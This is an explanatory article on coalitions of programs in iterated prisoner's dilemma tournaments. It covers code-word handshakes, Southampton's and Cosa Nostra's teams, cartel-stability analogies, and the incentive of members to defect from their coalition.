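# Internal defection and stability in coalitions of programs in the iterated prisoner's dilemma

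## The iterated prisoner's dilemma, its tournaments and coalitions of programs

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. In the iterated version, the same two players meet for many rounds and can respond to each other's earlier moves. Since about 1980, researchers have studied the iterated game by holding tournaments between computer programs. In some of these tournaments, programs recognised one another and played as a coalition against everyone else. Such a coalition can beat every independent entrant, but its rules lower some members' scores, and a member that broke the rules would often score more.

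According to the usual account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) follows, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation devised the prisoner's dilemma in early 1950. Albert Tucker added the story of two arrested partners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. The repeated game is as old as the single one, since Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row.

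### One round

Four payoffs define a round. The table gives the row player's points, using the values from most of the literature.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| Defect | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting earns more in both cases, so a player can choose it without guessing what the opponent will do. Two players who reason this way get 1 point each, but they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

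The game usually has a second condition, that 2R must be greater than T + S. Slany and Kienreich explain in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that cooperating twice has to earn more points than taking turns at betrayal. With the values above, each player averages 3 points a round from steady cooperation and 2.5 from taking turns.

The same inequality means that transferring points between partners lowers their combined score. When one program cooperates and its partner defects, the pair earns 5 points instead of the 6 from mutual cooperation, because the giver gets 3 fewer points and the receiver only 2 more. A coalition that funnels points to one member takes this loss in every round.

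### Why repetition helps

When the prisoner's dilemma is played over many rounds, a player can respond to an opponent's defection, which is impossible in a single round. Two simple programs that do this are Grim and tit-for-tat. Grim cooperates until its opponent first defects, then defects in every later round. John Nash described it in his comments on a draft of Flood's report and observed that it is an equilibrium strategy in a game with no fixed end, meaning that if both players use it, neither gains by changing alone. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move.

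How well these programs deter defection depends on the probability p that another round follows. Against grim, a player who always cooperates expects 3/(1 − p) points. A player who always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + p/(1 − p). Cooperation scores more when p is above (T − R)/(T − P), here 1/2. Tit-for-tat forgives, so its opponent can also defect once, cooperate through the single round of punishment, and then return to mutual cooperation. The opponent scores 5 and then 0 in those two rounds instead of 3 and 3, which is worse than steady cooperation when p is above (T − R)/(R − S), here 2/3.

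Cooperation unravels, at least in theory, when both players know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both players defect there. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People who play long games of known length mostly ignore this reasoning until the final few rounds. A program can time its defection more exactly. Glynatsi and Knight (2020) ran thousands of tournaments with matches of fixed length for *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, and DoubleCrosser, which is set to defect in the last two rounds, ranked among the best fifteen of 195 programs.

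Noise is a small chance that an intended move is replaced by its opposite. When two tit-for-tat programs play each other, one accidental defection starts a long run of alternating retaliation. If the match is long enough, their average score falls to (T + R + P + S)/4, or 2.25 points a round, even when errors are rare. The usual remedy is to leave some defections unpunished.

### How a tournament runs

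A program in this setting is a fixed strategy. Axelrod, the political scientist whose tournaments made the game famous, defines a strategy as a decision rule that gives the probability of cooperating as a function of the interaction so far. The designer submits the rule and cannot change it afterwards.

In a round robin, every program plays every other once, in a match of perhaps 200 rounds. Two programs that cooperate throughout earn 600 points each, and two that defect throughout earn 200 each. The organiser ranks the programs by their total or average points over all their matches. Axelrod also paired each program with a copy of itself and with a program that moves at random, while Glynatsi and Knight leave out self-play. Many organisers hide the length of a match or let chance decide it. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues,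 2025) reconstructs a tournament whose rules gave each round a 0.00346 chance of being the last, which puts p far above both of the thresholds worked out earlier. Organisers can also add noise, an option listed alongside an ecological model in *Axelrod Documentation*, the manual of Axelrod-Python, an open-source library for such experiments.

In an ecological tournament, scores decide how many copies of each program enter the next round robin. Suppose half of a large population always cooperates, the other half always defects, and copies are made in proportion to average score. In the first generation, the defectors average 3 points a round and the cooperators 1.5, so defectors make up two thirds of the second generation. Their average then falls to 2.33 because they meet fewer cooperators. By the third generation they are 82% of the population and their average has dropped again. A program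 that scores well by exploiting others does worse as those others become rarer, an effect that a single round robin would not show. *Notes on Axelrod's Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma (IPD) Tournaments* (Tesfatsion, 2003) lists an ecological tournament that Axelrod ran with entries from his second round robin.

Axelrod organised his first tournament in 1979. It drew 14 programs from researchers who had studied the game, and tit-for-tat, the simplest, scored the most points. He circulated the results, invited new entries and received 62. Tit-for-tat won again, and Axelrod attributed its success to its being nice (never the first to defect), quick to retaliate, forgiving and easy to understand. The code of the first tournament is lost, but the Fortran programs of the second survive, and Knight and colleagues ran them against one another 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs and a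 program by Otto Borufsen about 31%, so different random numbers might well have produced a different winner in 1980. Danny Champion's program originally came second but fell to twelfth in a version that corrected an uninitialised variable. It is unclear whether the bug affected the original result. The second tournament's programs were also unusually friendly, cooperating in 75% of moves. When Knight and colleagues put them into a field of 272, the best of them, Borufsen's, came 16th. Most of the programs ahead of it had been trained by machine learning. In his own summary, *A new preprint* (2025), Knight says that generalising from the second tournament is a mistake.

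Which program wins depends heavily on which other programs enter. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) shows this for the first tournament. The eight nice programs almost always cooperated with one another, so their order at the top depended largely on their scores against two lower-ranked entries, which Axelrod called kingmakers. Against one of these, tit-for-tat earned 597 points and the program that finished third earned 158. Rapoport and colleagues also recomputed the tournament in two stages, with three random groups of five and a final between the group winners. Over all 756,756 ways of drawing the groups, tit-for-tat won 11% of the time and the original runner-up 30%.

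Nobody had designed those two programs to be kingmakers. A coalition brings its own.

### What makes a coalition

A coalition is a set of programs that recognise one another and treat one another differently from programs outside the set, called outsiders. For example, a team from Southampton took the top three places in a 2004 tournament with programs that colluded to raise the scores of a few of them.

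Mutual cooperation is not enough to make two programs a coalition. Two tit-for-tats cooperate in every round, but each responds only to its opponent's moves, so it would also cooperate with any other program that cooperated, and it would retaliate against the other tit-for-tat after a defection. A coalition member also responds to whether its opponent belongs to the coalition. If two opponents cooperate equally consistently but only one belongs, the member will cooperate with that one and defect against the other.

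Programs in a tournament see only each other's moves, so a coalition member has to identify other members from those moves, usually from an agreed opening sequence called a handshake. *Collective Strategies with a Master-slave Mechanism Dominate in Spatial Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018) describes how a group of programs can use such a mechanism to recognise each other and then behave collectively. Formally, a member is still a decision rule over past moves, like every other entrant, but it uses a few of those moves as identification.

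This makes coalitions hard to identify from a record of play. In a 2005 league that admitted only independent programs, Slany and Kienreich noticed two low-scoring entries that kept cooperating with the league's winner while the winner defected. The same two entries did this for Slany and Kienreich's own program, which came second, but not for standard programs such as tit-for-tat. This looked exactly like collusion, but Slany and Kienreich had arranged none. They concluded that the two top programs' routines for repairing broken cooperation had accidentally triggered unconditional cooperation in the other two, without any agreement between the programmers.

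### Programs, designers and what they count

A program has no interests, so it is no worse off for giving up points to a partner in every round. The interests belong to its designer, the person or system that chose the program. Asking whether a member would defect against its coalition therefore means asking whether its designer would have done better by submitting a different program.

"Defect" has two senses here. In the game, it means playing D. A program commits internal defection when it breaks its coalition's rules while the other members still treat it as a member. If the rules require defecting against every non-member, a program can commit internal defection by cooperating with one.

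The number of designers also matters. A single designer who enters a whole team and cares only about its best result loses nothing when the other programs score badly, and has no reason to change them. Slany and Kienreich entered their teams with that aim. They also note that Slany taught 750 computer science students a year and could in theory have enticed all of them to take part. If each student had been graded on their own program's score, students whose programs played supporting roles would have had a reason to rewrite them.

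Designers can judge a program by its total points or by how many matches it wins, and the two measures can give very different results. Axelrod told entrants to maximise points. Tit-for-tat can never outscore an opponent, since it never defects more often than the opponent does, and in the first tournament it came first by points and last by matches won. Rapoport and colleagues compared the two rankings and found a correlation of −0.103, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Among the 223 programs of the 2004 tournament, the correlation was −0.45.

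Finishing first in the table is a different aim from scoring as many points as possible, because a program can also rise when its rivals score less. If a coalition member that always defects against outsiders plays tit-for-tat for 200 rounds, it gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the others, for a total of 204, and tit-for-tat gets 199. Each would have scored 600 if both had cooperated throughout. Defecting therefore lowers the member's score by 396 points, but it also lowers a competitor's by 401, which helps a designer who wants another member of the coalition to finish first.

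Tribute follows the same logic. A member cooperates with a leader, a fellow member whom the coalition helps to win, while the leader defects on it. Over 200 rounds the leader gets 1,000 points and the member gets 0, which is 200 fewer in total than if both had cooperated. The unequal roles come from the aim of placing someone first. If all the members played for points instead, the coalition would have little use for tribute or hostility and would play much like a group of tit-for-tats.

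Suppose each program in a coalition has its own designer, who can change that program while all the others stay as they are. The coalition is internally stable if no member gains by breaking the rules or leaving while the others stay and follow the rules, and externally stable if no outsider gains by joining. This is Nash's test for an equilibrium, with whole programs as the choices and tournament results as the payoffs. Selection over many generations poses a related problem, but there scores, rather than designers, determine which programs continue. A designer seeking more points would most obviously change a member that sacrifices points to its leader, since it earns 0 in each round with the leader and would earn 1 by defecting back.

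## How members recognise one another and divide the roles

A member can sacrifice points for its leader only if something in the match distinguishes the leader from other opponents. Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma tournament*, credit the first such arrangement to Jean-Paul Delahaye and Philippe Mathieu, who experimented in the early 1990s with a "master" and its "slaves". Their tournament had no noise and one extra option: a player could leave a match and collect 2 points for each remaining round. The slaves defected for 50 moves and then always cooperated, whoever the opponent was. Most programs left early to escape the mutual defection. The master stayed, found out after round 50 that it was facing a slave, and defected from then on. With the usual payoffs, the master scored 50 points less over the first 50 rounds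 than if it had left at the start, but 3 points more in every later round, so staying gave it a higher total in any match longer than 66 rounds. The slaves scored badly and the master consistently won.

Slany and Kienreich's claim is older, since Slany entered a first version of their coalition in a competition in 1988. In Delahaye and Mathieu's version, only the master recognised other members. A slave would have cooperated with any other program that waited long enough.

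### Code words as opening moves

Rogers and colleagues at the University of Southampton made recognition mutual. Each of their programs starts every match with a fixed sequence of moves, whatever the opponent does. The sequence is a binary code word, with 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection. The program compares its opponent's opening moves with its stored code words and uses the result to choose how to play the rest of the match. The leader has one code word and the ordinary members share another, which makes it harder for an outsider to pass as the leader.

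| | Against an ordinary member | Against the leader | Against an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary member | Cooperates | Cooperates (tribute) | Defects |
| Leader | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates twice, then plays tit-for-tat |

The leader meets another leader only when the organiser pairs it with a copy of itself. It plays tit-for-tat against outsiders. Rogers and colleagues chose tit-for-tat over stronger programs because it is well understood and they wanted to measure what the team added.

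In a noisy tournament, the team has an advantage that does not depend on tribute. Accidental defections reduce the average score of two tit-for-tat players to about 2.25 points a round. Two ordinary members ignore accidents because each has already recognised the other as a member. If noise flips one move in ten, a pair that always intends to cooperate averages 2.89 points a round. Rogers and colleagues compare this with kin selection in biology, where animals behave altruistically towards those they recognise as relatives.

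### How long the handshake should be

A longer code word leaves fewer rounds in which to use the result. A shorter one lets more outsiders through, because an opponent may happen to open with the same moves. Rogers and colleagues express reliability as two probabilities. For a code word of L moves there are 2^L possible openings, and two of them belong to the team. Averaged over all choices of code word, the chance of correctly telling an outsider from a team member is

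Pd = 1 − 2/2^L.

Two members recognise each other only if both play their code words without an error. If γ is the noise level, the chance of that is

Pr = (1 − γ)^(2L).

With three moves and 10% noise, Pd is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75 and Pr is 0.9^6 = 0.531, so members fail to recognise each other in almost half of their meetings. Seven moves would raise Pd to 0.984 but lower Pr to 0.229. Without noise, Pr is always 1. The best length in the experiments was about seven moves without noise and three with 10% noise. Neither length depended on the size of the team or the number of rivals.

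Engineers face the same problem when they send data over an unreliable line, and Rogers and colleagues adopted their solution, the error-correcting code. Such a code turns each short word into a longer message, and any two valid messages differ in several places. A message with a few flipped moves is still closer to the original than to any other valid message, so the receiver can recover the word. The single-block Hamming code turns a 4-bit word into seven moves and can correct one error. The [15,5] BCH code turns a 5-bit word into fifteen moves and can correct three errors.

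| Opening, at 10% noise | Moves | Pd | Pr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct code word | 3 | 0.750 | 0.531 |
| Hamming, one block | 7 | 0.875 | 0.723 |
| Hamming, two blocks | 14 | 0.992 | 0.527 |
| [15,5] BCH | 15 | 0.937 | 0.892 |

At this noise level, fifteen moves contain one or two errors on average, and the chance of more than three is under 6%. Members therefore recognise the 15-move BCH code most reliably, even though it is the longest message in the table. Two Hamming blocks take nearly as many moves but can correct only one error per block, so recognition is no better than with the plain three-move word. The BCH code takes up 15 of the 200 rounds, but its extra reliability more than makes up for them. In a team of five, the leader scored 1.141 times as much as an ordinary tit-for-tat with the direct code word and 1.221 times as much with the BCH code.

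The formula for Pd gives an average, and a particular code word can do much worse. A code word of pure cooperation would match the opening of every nice program. For their competition entries, Rogers and colleagues therefore tested every choice of code words against a set of standard programs and kept the pair that caused the fewest mistakes.

### How often the team won in experiments

That set contained 18 rivals, including tit-for-tat, Grim, programs that repeat a fixed pattern, and stronger entries such as Gradual, a version of tit-for-tat that retaliates for longer after each new defection. Rogers and colleagues added teams of two to five programs, each with one leader, and ran the round robin 1,000 times with matches of 200 rounds.

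The leader averaged 2.568 points a round with the BCH code, 10% noise and a team of five. The four ordinary members came next at about 2.29, ahead of the best rival, Gradual, at 2.218. Tit-for-tat scored 2.103 in the same field, so most of the leader's success came from its team. With a team of two, the leader scored 2.344, just behind Gradual's 2.347.

Averages do not show how often a team finishes first. Rogers and colleagues counted that over 500 runs at each noise level.

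| Noise | Team of two | Team of three | Team of four | Team of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 36% | 83% | 90% |
| 5% | 43% | 91% | 95% | 96% |
| 10% | 48% | 86% | 92% | 96% |
| 15% | 44% | 79% | 91% | 93% |
| 20% | 36% | 69% | 87% | 93% |

A team that depends on signalling wins more often with noise than without it, because noise damages its rivals' cooperation faster than it damages the team's handshake. In a noise-free round robin without any team, tit-for-tat averaged 2.647 and the best program, Adaptive, averaged 2.888. A leader that plays tit-for-tat against outsiders therefore starts well behind, and the points it gains from a single member cannot close the gap.

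The figures for small teams are less certain than the sampling error of about one percentage point suggests. An earlier version of the work, *Error-Correcting Codes for Team Coordination within a Noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2006), gave a team of two a 22.4% chance of winning at 10% noise, less than half the later figure. The text of the 2007 article still quotes two percentages from the old table, which is why it disagrees with the new table. The two versions agree much better for teams of four or five, which won at least 87% of the time in both versions when there was any noise.

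### Godfather and Hitmen

Slany and Kienreich's coalition, Cosa Nostra, has a leader called the Godfather and as many Hitmen as the organiser will admit. Its handshake is shorter than Southampton's, but the programs repeat it throughout the match. In the first round the Godfather cooperates and the Hitman defects. In the next two rounds the Hitman cooperates while the Godfather moves at random, and the Godfather's two moves determine the length of the current cycle. Two defections set it to 26 rounds, two cooperations to 8, and the mixed pairs to 15 and 19. For the rest of the cycle the Godfather defects and the Hitman cooperates. They then repeat the handshake, so an impostor would have to get the timing right every time.

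The Godfather loses between 5 and 9 points per cycle to the handshake. It loses 5 in the round where it cooperates and the Hitman defects, and 2 more for each random move that turns out to be cooperation. In an average cycle of 17 rounds it loses 7 points, so it earns about 4.6 points a round from a Hitman, close to the maximum of 5.

If the opponent makes an unexpected move, each program abandons the arrangement for good. The Hitman defects for the rest of the match, and the Godfather switches to OmegaTitForTat, a version of tit-for-tat designed to repair broken cooperation, which Slany and Kienreich also entered separately. Two Hitmen treat each other as outsiders, because both open with a defection where a Godfather would cooperate, and they defect against each other to the end. Unlike Hitmen, Southampton's ordinary members cooperate with one another.

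### The competitions of 2004 and 2005

Both teams entered the competitions that Graham Kendall and others organised for the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's tournaments. The rules allowed a designer to enter several programs, and there were separate leagues with and without noise.

The 2004 tournament did not limit the number of entries. Rogers and colleagues submitted four teams of 28, which used the single-block Hamming code and differed in how their leaders and members played. These 112 programs, the same number that Slany and Kienreich counted, made up just over half of the field of 223. *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma* (Grossman, 2004), an article for Wired, gives a smaller figure of 60. The team told Grossman that around 20 would have been enough to win.

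Southampton took the top three places in the noise-free league. Its best leader scored 117,057 points, and the next program from outside the team, Grim, scored 100,611. Grim probably owed its high place to the team as well. Against an opponent that always defects, Grim stops cooperating after a single loss, whereas OmegaTitForTat, seven points behind, kept trying to restore cooperation. A Southampton leader also won the noisy league, the victory that the University of Southampton (2004) announced. Rogers and colleagues report that the winner led the next competing player by 13%, but they don't say which league they mean.

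For 2005 the organisers set a limit of 20 programs per institution, and more designers entered teams. The Godfather won the noise-free league of 192 programs, and leaders of different teams held three of the top four places. Southampton won the noisy league of 165 programs, using the BCH code this time. Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, give the Southampton leader's average as 433.8 points per 200-round match. The leader of a team by Jia-wei Li came second with 414.1. Au and Nau's own DBSz, the best independent program, came third with 408.0. It builds a model of its opponent and waits to see whether an unexpected move recurs before responding to it.

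Au and Nau also counted how often each leader defected while a member of its own team cooperated. Southampton's leader did so in 64% of rounds, Li's in 47% and the Godfather in 10%. Southampton's figure is close to the 67% expected from its code, given that recognition succeeds with probability 0.892, the handshake leaves 185 of the 200 rounds, and noise changes neither move in 81% of those. The Godfather's low figure also makes sense, because Cosa Nostra has no means of correcting errors caused by noise. At 10% noise, at least one of the two moves is flipped in 19% of rounds, so an error should occur within the first five or six rounds. The Godfather and its Hitmen spent 77% of their rounds in mutual defection.

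In the experiments, the ordinary members finished directly behind their leader, but they did not do so in the 2005 league. Southampton's programs averaged 379.9 points in the league with the leader included, or about 377 for the ordinary members alone, while tit-for-tat scored 388.2. Members made up a smaller share of the field than in the experiments, and they also met two other teams that defected against them, which the experiments had not included.

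### Four types of coalition

Slany and Kienreich classify coalitions by whether the members are equals or serve a leader, and by whether they are at peace or at war with outsiders. They call a coalition of equals a democracy and one with a leader an empire. At peace, members play outsiders as a good independent program would. At war, ordinary members always defect against outsiders, but the leader of an empire cooperates with outsiders who cooperate with it. Southampton's team was an empire at war, and so was Cosa Nostra, except that its Hitmen also fought one another.

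In Claim 8.1, Slany and Kienreich rank the four types under simplifying assumptions. They assume that handshakes don't reduce scores, that independent programs and peaceful coalitions all earn R from one another, and that any meeting with a hostile member gives both sides P. A field of 100 programs, with 20 in a coalition of each type and 20 independents, can illustrate the ranking if we ignore the small difference that a leader makes to the count.

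| Program | From its own coalition | From the other 80 | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, at war | 20 × 5 | 60 × 3 + 20 × 1 | 3.0 |
| Leader, at peace | 20 × 5 | 40 × 3 + 40 × 1 | 2.6 |
| Equal, at peace | 20 × 3 | 40 × 3 + 40 × 1 | 2.2 |
| Equal, at war | 20 × 3 | 80 × 1 | 1.4 |

An independent program also averages 2.2. Both leaders collect the same tribute, and their scores differ only because of the 20 hostile members of the warring empire, from each of whom the peaceful leader earns 1 point a round instead of 3. War therefore helps a leader by lowering its rivals' scores without lowering its own. Equals who go to war lower their own scores, and for them it is the worst choice of the four.

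Size can reverse this order. Equals at war outscore equals at peace once they make up more than half of all entrants, because they then meet more friends than enemies. According to Slany and Kienreich, they can even outscore the leader of an empire if the democracy has more than (T − P)/(R − P) times as many members as the empire, which is twice as many with the usual payoffs. This is correct if the two coalitions fill the whole tournament, in which case the democracy holds over two thirds of the places. The formula is wrong when independents take part, because it includes a payoff of R for the warring equals from programs they defect against. Under the same assumptions, each independent raises the required size by one. Against an empire of 20 in a field with 60 independents, the democracy would need more than 100 members.

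The claim also covers a leader that plays less skilfully against outsiders than the best independent program does. Suppose the leader earns B a round from outsiders and the independent earns A. In a field of n programs, a peaceful empire needs more than n(A − B)/(T − B) members for its leader to outscore the independent, and an empire at war needs more than n(A − B)/(T − B − P + A). If A is 3 and B is 2.5, the peaceful empire needs over 20% of the field and the empire at war needs just over 11%.

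The 2005 noisy league offers a rough check, since Southampton's leader was a tit-for-tat competing with better independent programs. In *An Analysis of Derived Belief Strategy's Performance*, Au (2006) recalculated the scores after removing equal numbers of ordinary members from all three large teams. Southampton's leader stayed first until about nine of its 19 members were removed, when DBSz overtook it. For each member removed per team, DBSz gained 3.9 points on average and Southampton's leader gained 0.33. DBSz had been earning about 260 points from each match with a hostile member and about 530 from each match with a program it could cooperate with. Much of the teams' advantage had therefore come from keeping their rivals' scores down, as the claim predicts. The check is only rough because removing members from all three teams also relieved Southampton's leader of hostile opponents.

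In a comment on Bertram (2004), *Iterated PD*, a blog post about Southampton's victory, Patri Friedman objected that the extra entries had used no resources, whereas real soldiers and martyrs use up resources before they die. Slany and Kienreich had tried to exploit this in 2004 with a second empire of 11,110 clones, but the organisers admitted only one clone. Slany and Kienreich estimated that each further clone would have given their leader, the Godfather, 1,000 points and every outsider 200. A hundred more would have lifted the Godfather from sixth place to first, with 196,291 points against 137,057 for Southampton's best program.

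## What a member gains by defecting against its own coalition

When a coalition has a leader and is at war with outsiders, each ordinary member has three duties. It cooperates with the leader while the leader defects, it defects against outsiders, and it cooperates with its fellow members. A member could earn more points by breaking any one of these duties, so there are three forms of internal defection.

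A member that withholds tribute, by defecting after it recognises the leader, earns 1 point a round from the leader instead of 0. It can earn more if the leader stops trying to exploit it. In Cosa Nostra, for example, an unexpected defection makes the Godfather switch to OmegaTitForTat. If the Hitman then cooperates, the two can settle into mutual cooperation and earn 3 points each a round.

A member spares outsiders if it plays them as a good independent program would, even though the coalition's rules require it to defect against them. Against an outsider that reciprocates cooperation, this earns the member 3 points a round instead of 1.

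A member that defects on fellow members while its handshake keeps them cooperating earns 5 points a round instead of 3. Rogers and colleagues built in a check against this. After a Southampton program recognises an ordinary member, it checks whether that program cooperates, with some allowance for noise, and defects if it doesn't. The check can't protect ordinary members from a false leader, because they are designed to accept defection from the leader. Rogers and colleagues thought a false leader extremely unlikely, since an outsider meets each program only once and has little chance to learn the leader's code word. But the designer of an ordinary member already knows the code word, because the member needs it to recognise the leader. Slany and Kienreich's Cosa Nostra has the same weakness, since the Hitman's code contains the rule for the gaps between handshakes.

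Fellow members can't see whether a program spares outsiders, because every match has two players and a program observes only its own matches. A mimic, which gives the handshake and takes the benefits of membership without fulfilling its duties, can therefore follow the rules with every other member and still ignore the rule about outsiders.

### Leaving a cartel and cheating inside it

Economists have studied a similar problem in cartels, groups of firms that agree to keep prices high. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) introduced the terms internal and external stability. In its model, k of n identical firms form a cartel and set the market price. The remaining firms accept that price and sell as much as they like. Members must restrict output to keep the price high, so a member always earns less than a firm outside the cartel.

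Let π_in(k) be the profit of a member when the cartel has k firms, and π_out(k) the profit of an outsider. The cartel is internally stable if no member gains by leaving:

π_out(k − 1) ≤ π_in(k).

It is externally stable if no outsider gains by joining:

π_in(k + 1) ≤ π_out(k).

Outsiders earn more than members, but a firm does not always gain by leaving, because the cartel then has less control over output and the price falls. The firm has to compare its present profit with what an outsider would earn at the lower price. d'Aspremont and colleagues give an example with n firms in which demand at price p is n(1 − p) and producing q units costs a firm q²/2. With ten firms, a member of a three-firm cartel earns 0.1279 and would earn 0.1275 if it left. An outsider earns 0.1308 and would earn 0.1302 if it joined. Three is the only stable size in this example for any industry of four or more firms.

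d’Aspremont and colleagues prove that some stable size always exists when the number of firms is finite. Start with a cartel of one and let firms join for as long as joining pays. When it stops paying, no outsider wants to join. The last firm to join doesn't want to leave either, because joining has just raised its profit, and the other members are in the same position since all the firms are identical.

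In this model a firm is either in the cartel or out of it, and can't stay in while secretly breaking the agreement. In *On the Stability of Collusion*, d'Aspremont and Gabszewicz (1986) mention the temptation to cheat separately, quoting F. M. Scherer on cartel members who "chisel" by selling slightly below the fixed price. They also note that members might secretly make deals with people outside their group, which is close to what a mimic does when it spares outsiders. A coalition of programs is internally stable only if no member can gain by leaving or cheating.

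### A field of 100 programs

A hypothetical field shows how different these two temptations can be. Suppose 20 of 100 programs form a leaderless coalition at war, and the 80 outsiders all reciprocate. The figures below are calculations, not tournament results. They give each program's total points per round against its 99 opponents, ignoring noise and the handshake.

| Program | From members | From outsiders | Total |
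|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal member | 19 × 3 | 80 × 1 | 137 |
| Outsider | 20 × 1 | 79 × 3 | 257 |
| Mimic that spares outsiders | 19 × 3 | 80 × 3 | 297 |

The loyal member scores the lowest of the three because it gives up 2 points a round against each of 80 outsiders, while each outsider gives up 2 points a round against only 20 members.

With m members in the field, a loyal member scores 2m + 97, an outsider scores 297 − 2m and a mimic scores 297. A loyal member therefore outscores an outsider only when m is above 50, which is more than half the field. A member that left would score 299 − 2m, because its departure would shrink the coalition and it would face one hostile program fewer than the present outsiders do. Staying beats leaving when the coalition has at least 51 members, and an outsider gains by joining a coalition of at least 50.

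The cartel in the earlier example stops growing at three firms because it raises the price for outsiders too, which makes staying out attractive. A hostile coalition instead harms outsiders, and the harm increases as it grows. It loses members when it is below half the field and attracts new ones when it is above half, so no size from 1 to 99 is both internally and externally stable. If programs could only join or leave, the coalition would end up with either no members or every program in the field.

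A mimic outscores a loyal member by 2 points for each outsider, or 2(100 − m) in total, so its advantage disappears only when there are no outsiders left. In a coalition of 60, a loyal member scores 217. It would score 179 if it left and 297 if it became a mimic. A coalition can therefore be large enough that a member would lose by leaving but still gain by mimicry.

A mimic that also exploited its fellow members would score 335 if they never responded, 38 more than a mimic that cooperates with them. If they noticed at once and defected from then on, it would score 259, or 38 less. Exploiting members therefore helps the mimic only if they are slow to catch it, a risk it does not run by sparing outsiders.

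The handshake makes little difference to these results. If a mimic earned only 1 point a round during a 15-move handshake, it would lose about 15 of its 297 points in a 200-round match. Unforgiving outsiders matter more, because a usable handshake contains at least one defection and Grim never cooperates after its opponent defects. If about a quarter of the outsiders played Grim, the mimic would do no better than an outsider, though it would still score well above a loyal member.

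A designer who cares about rank also has a reason to enter a mimic. With one mimic and 19 loyal members, the mimic scores 297, the outsiders 259 and the loyal members 137. The mimic's 38-point lead comes entirely from the other members' attacks on the outsiders. If all 20 members became mimics, every program in the field would score 297. A designer who wants to finish first with a mimic therefore needs the other members to stay loyal.

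### What a leader adds

If one of the 20 members is a leader that follows Southampton's rules, the leader scores 335 points a round, each outsider scores 259, and each loyal ordinary member scores 134.

| What an ordinary member does | Points per round |
|---|---|
| Stays loyal | 134 |
| Withholds tribute, and the leader keeps defecting | 135 |
| Withholds tribute, and the leader begins to cooperate | 137 |
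| Pays tribute but spares outsiders | 294 |
| Opens as the leader and plays as the leader does | 333 |

A member gains between 1 and 3 points by withholding tribute from the leader, and 160 by ending its hostility towards outsiders. Tribute is the more conspicuous sacrifice because the member gets nothing from the leader, but there is only one leader, while hostility loses the member 2 points against each of 80 outsiders.

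The leader, however, depends more on tribute than on hostility. If all 19 ordinary members gave tribute but were not hostile to outsiders, each outsider would score 297 and the leader would still win with 335. If they all withheld tribute but stayed hostile, a leader that kept defecting on them would score 259, the same as the outsiders. A coalition with separate designers could drop the hostility rule in this field, which would remove most of the temptation to cheat, and its leader would still win. The leader would need hostility only if it played worse against outsiders than the best independent program did.

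Tribute becomes a large loss when there are many leaders. Each additional leader lowers the score of a member that spares outsiders by 3 points and raises each outsider's score by 2. With eight leaders among the 20 members, the mimic and the outsider both score 273, so even a program that ignores the rule on hostility no longer gains from membership.

### The argument that members have no reason to take part

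The day after Southampton announced its victory in 2004, the statistician Cosma Shalizi argued in *Strong Reciprocity Rules OK* (2004) that the team's method would not survive outside a tournament. His argument has four steps:

1. A leader gets its high score from members that let it defect on them forever and receive nothing in return.
2. A different program would do better than such a member. It would use the code to recognise leaders, always defect against them, and play tit-for-tat with everyone else.
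3. The sacrificed members therefore have "exactly no incentive to participate in the arrangement".
4. Without those members, the leaders will not do well either.

He concluded that the arrangement was not evolutionarily stable and that Southampton's strategies were unlikely to appear in real social dilemmas.

In the example with one leader, the program that Shalizi describes would score 295 points a round, 161 more than a loyal member: 1 from the leader, 54 from the other ordinary members and 240 from the outsiders. Of the extra points, 160 come from playing tit-for-tat with outsiders and only 1 from refusing tribute, although the argument presents tribute as the main problem.

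*Rumors of Tit-for-Tat's Death Greatly Exaggerated* (2004), a post on the blog Agoraphilia, focuses instead on hostility to outsiders. It describes a mutant that follows all of Southampton's rules except that it plays tit-for-tat with outsiders, and predicts that this mutant would do better than the standard program, especially if tit-for-tat was common in the field. The post makes an exception for members with a fixed duty to pay tribute, which it expects to do badly with or without the mutation. The example suggests that this exception is too broad, because a mutant that pays tribute to one leader still scores 294, well above the outsiders' 259, and does badly only if there are many leaders.

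A commenter on the post proposed a coalition without fixed roles. Two members would exchange their current scores during the handshake, and the one with the lower score would sacrifice itself for the other. The commenter pointed out that a mutant could give a false score and collect tribute it wasn't owed. If mutants also played tit-for-tat with outsiders, the commenter expected the arrangement to turn into tit-for-tat over time.

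The last step of Shalizi's argument is too strong for Southampton's leader, which played tit-for-tat against strangers. If the other members stopped serving it, it would lose its advantage but still do about as well as any other tit-for-tat program. The second step, that a loyal member could score more with a different program, matters most for internal stability, so replies to Shalizi should be judged mainly by how well they answer it.

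### One designer for the whole team

One reply is that nobody in 2004 needed an incentive to take part. Lewis (2004) credits the winning solution to one team in *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team*, the announcement from Southampton's School of Electronics and Computer Science. A participant in the MetaFilter discussion *TFT KO'd by TSG in IPD* (2004) said that two colluding players can amount to one player. According to Grossman, the sacrificed programs were "utter failures" at the bottom of the table, but their designers had also entered the programs at the top.

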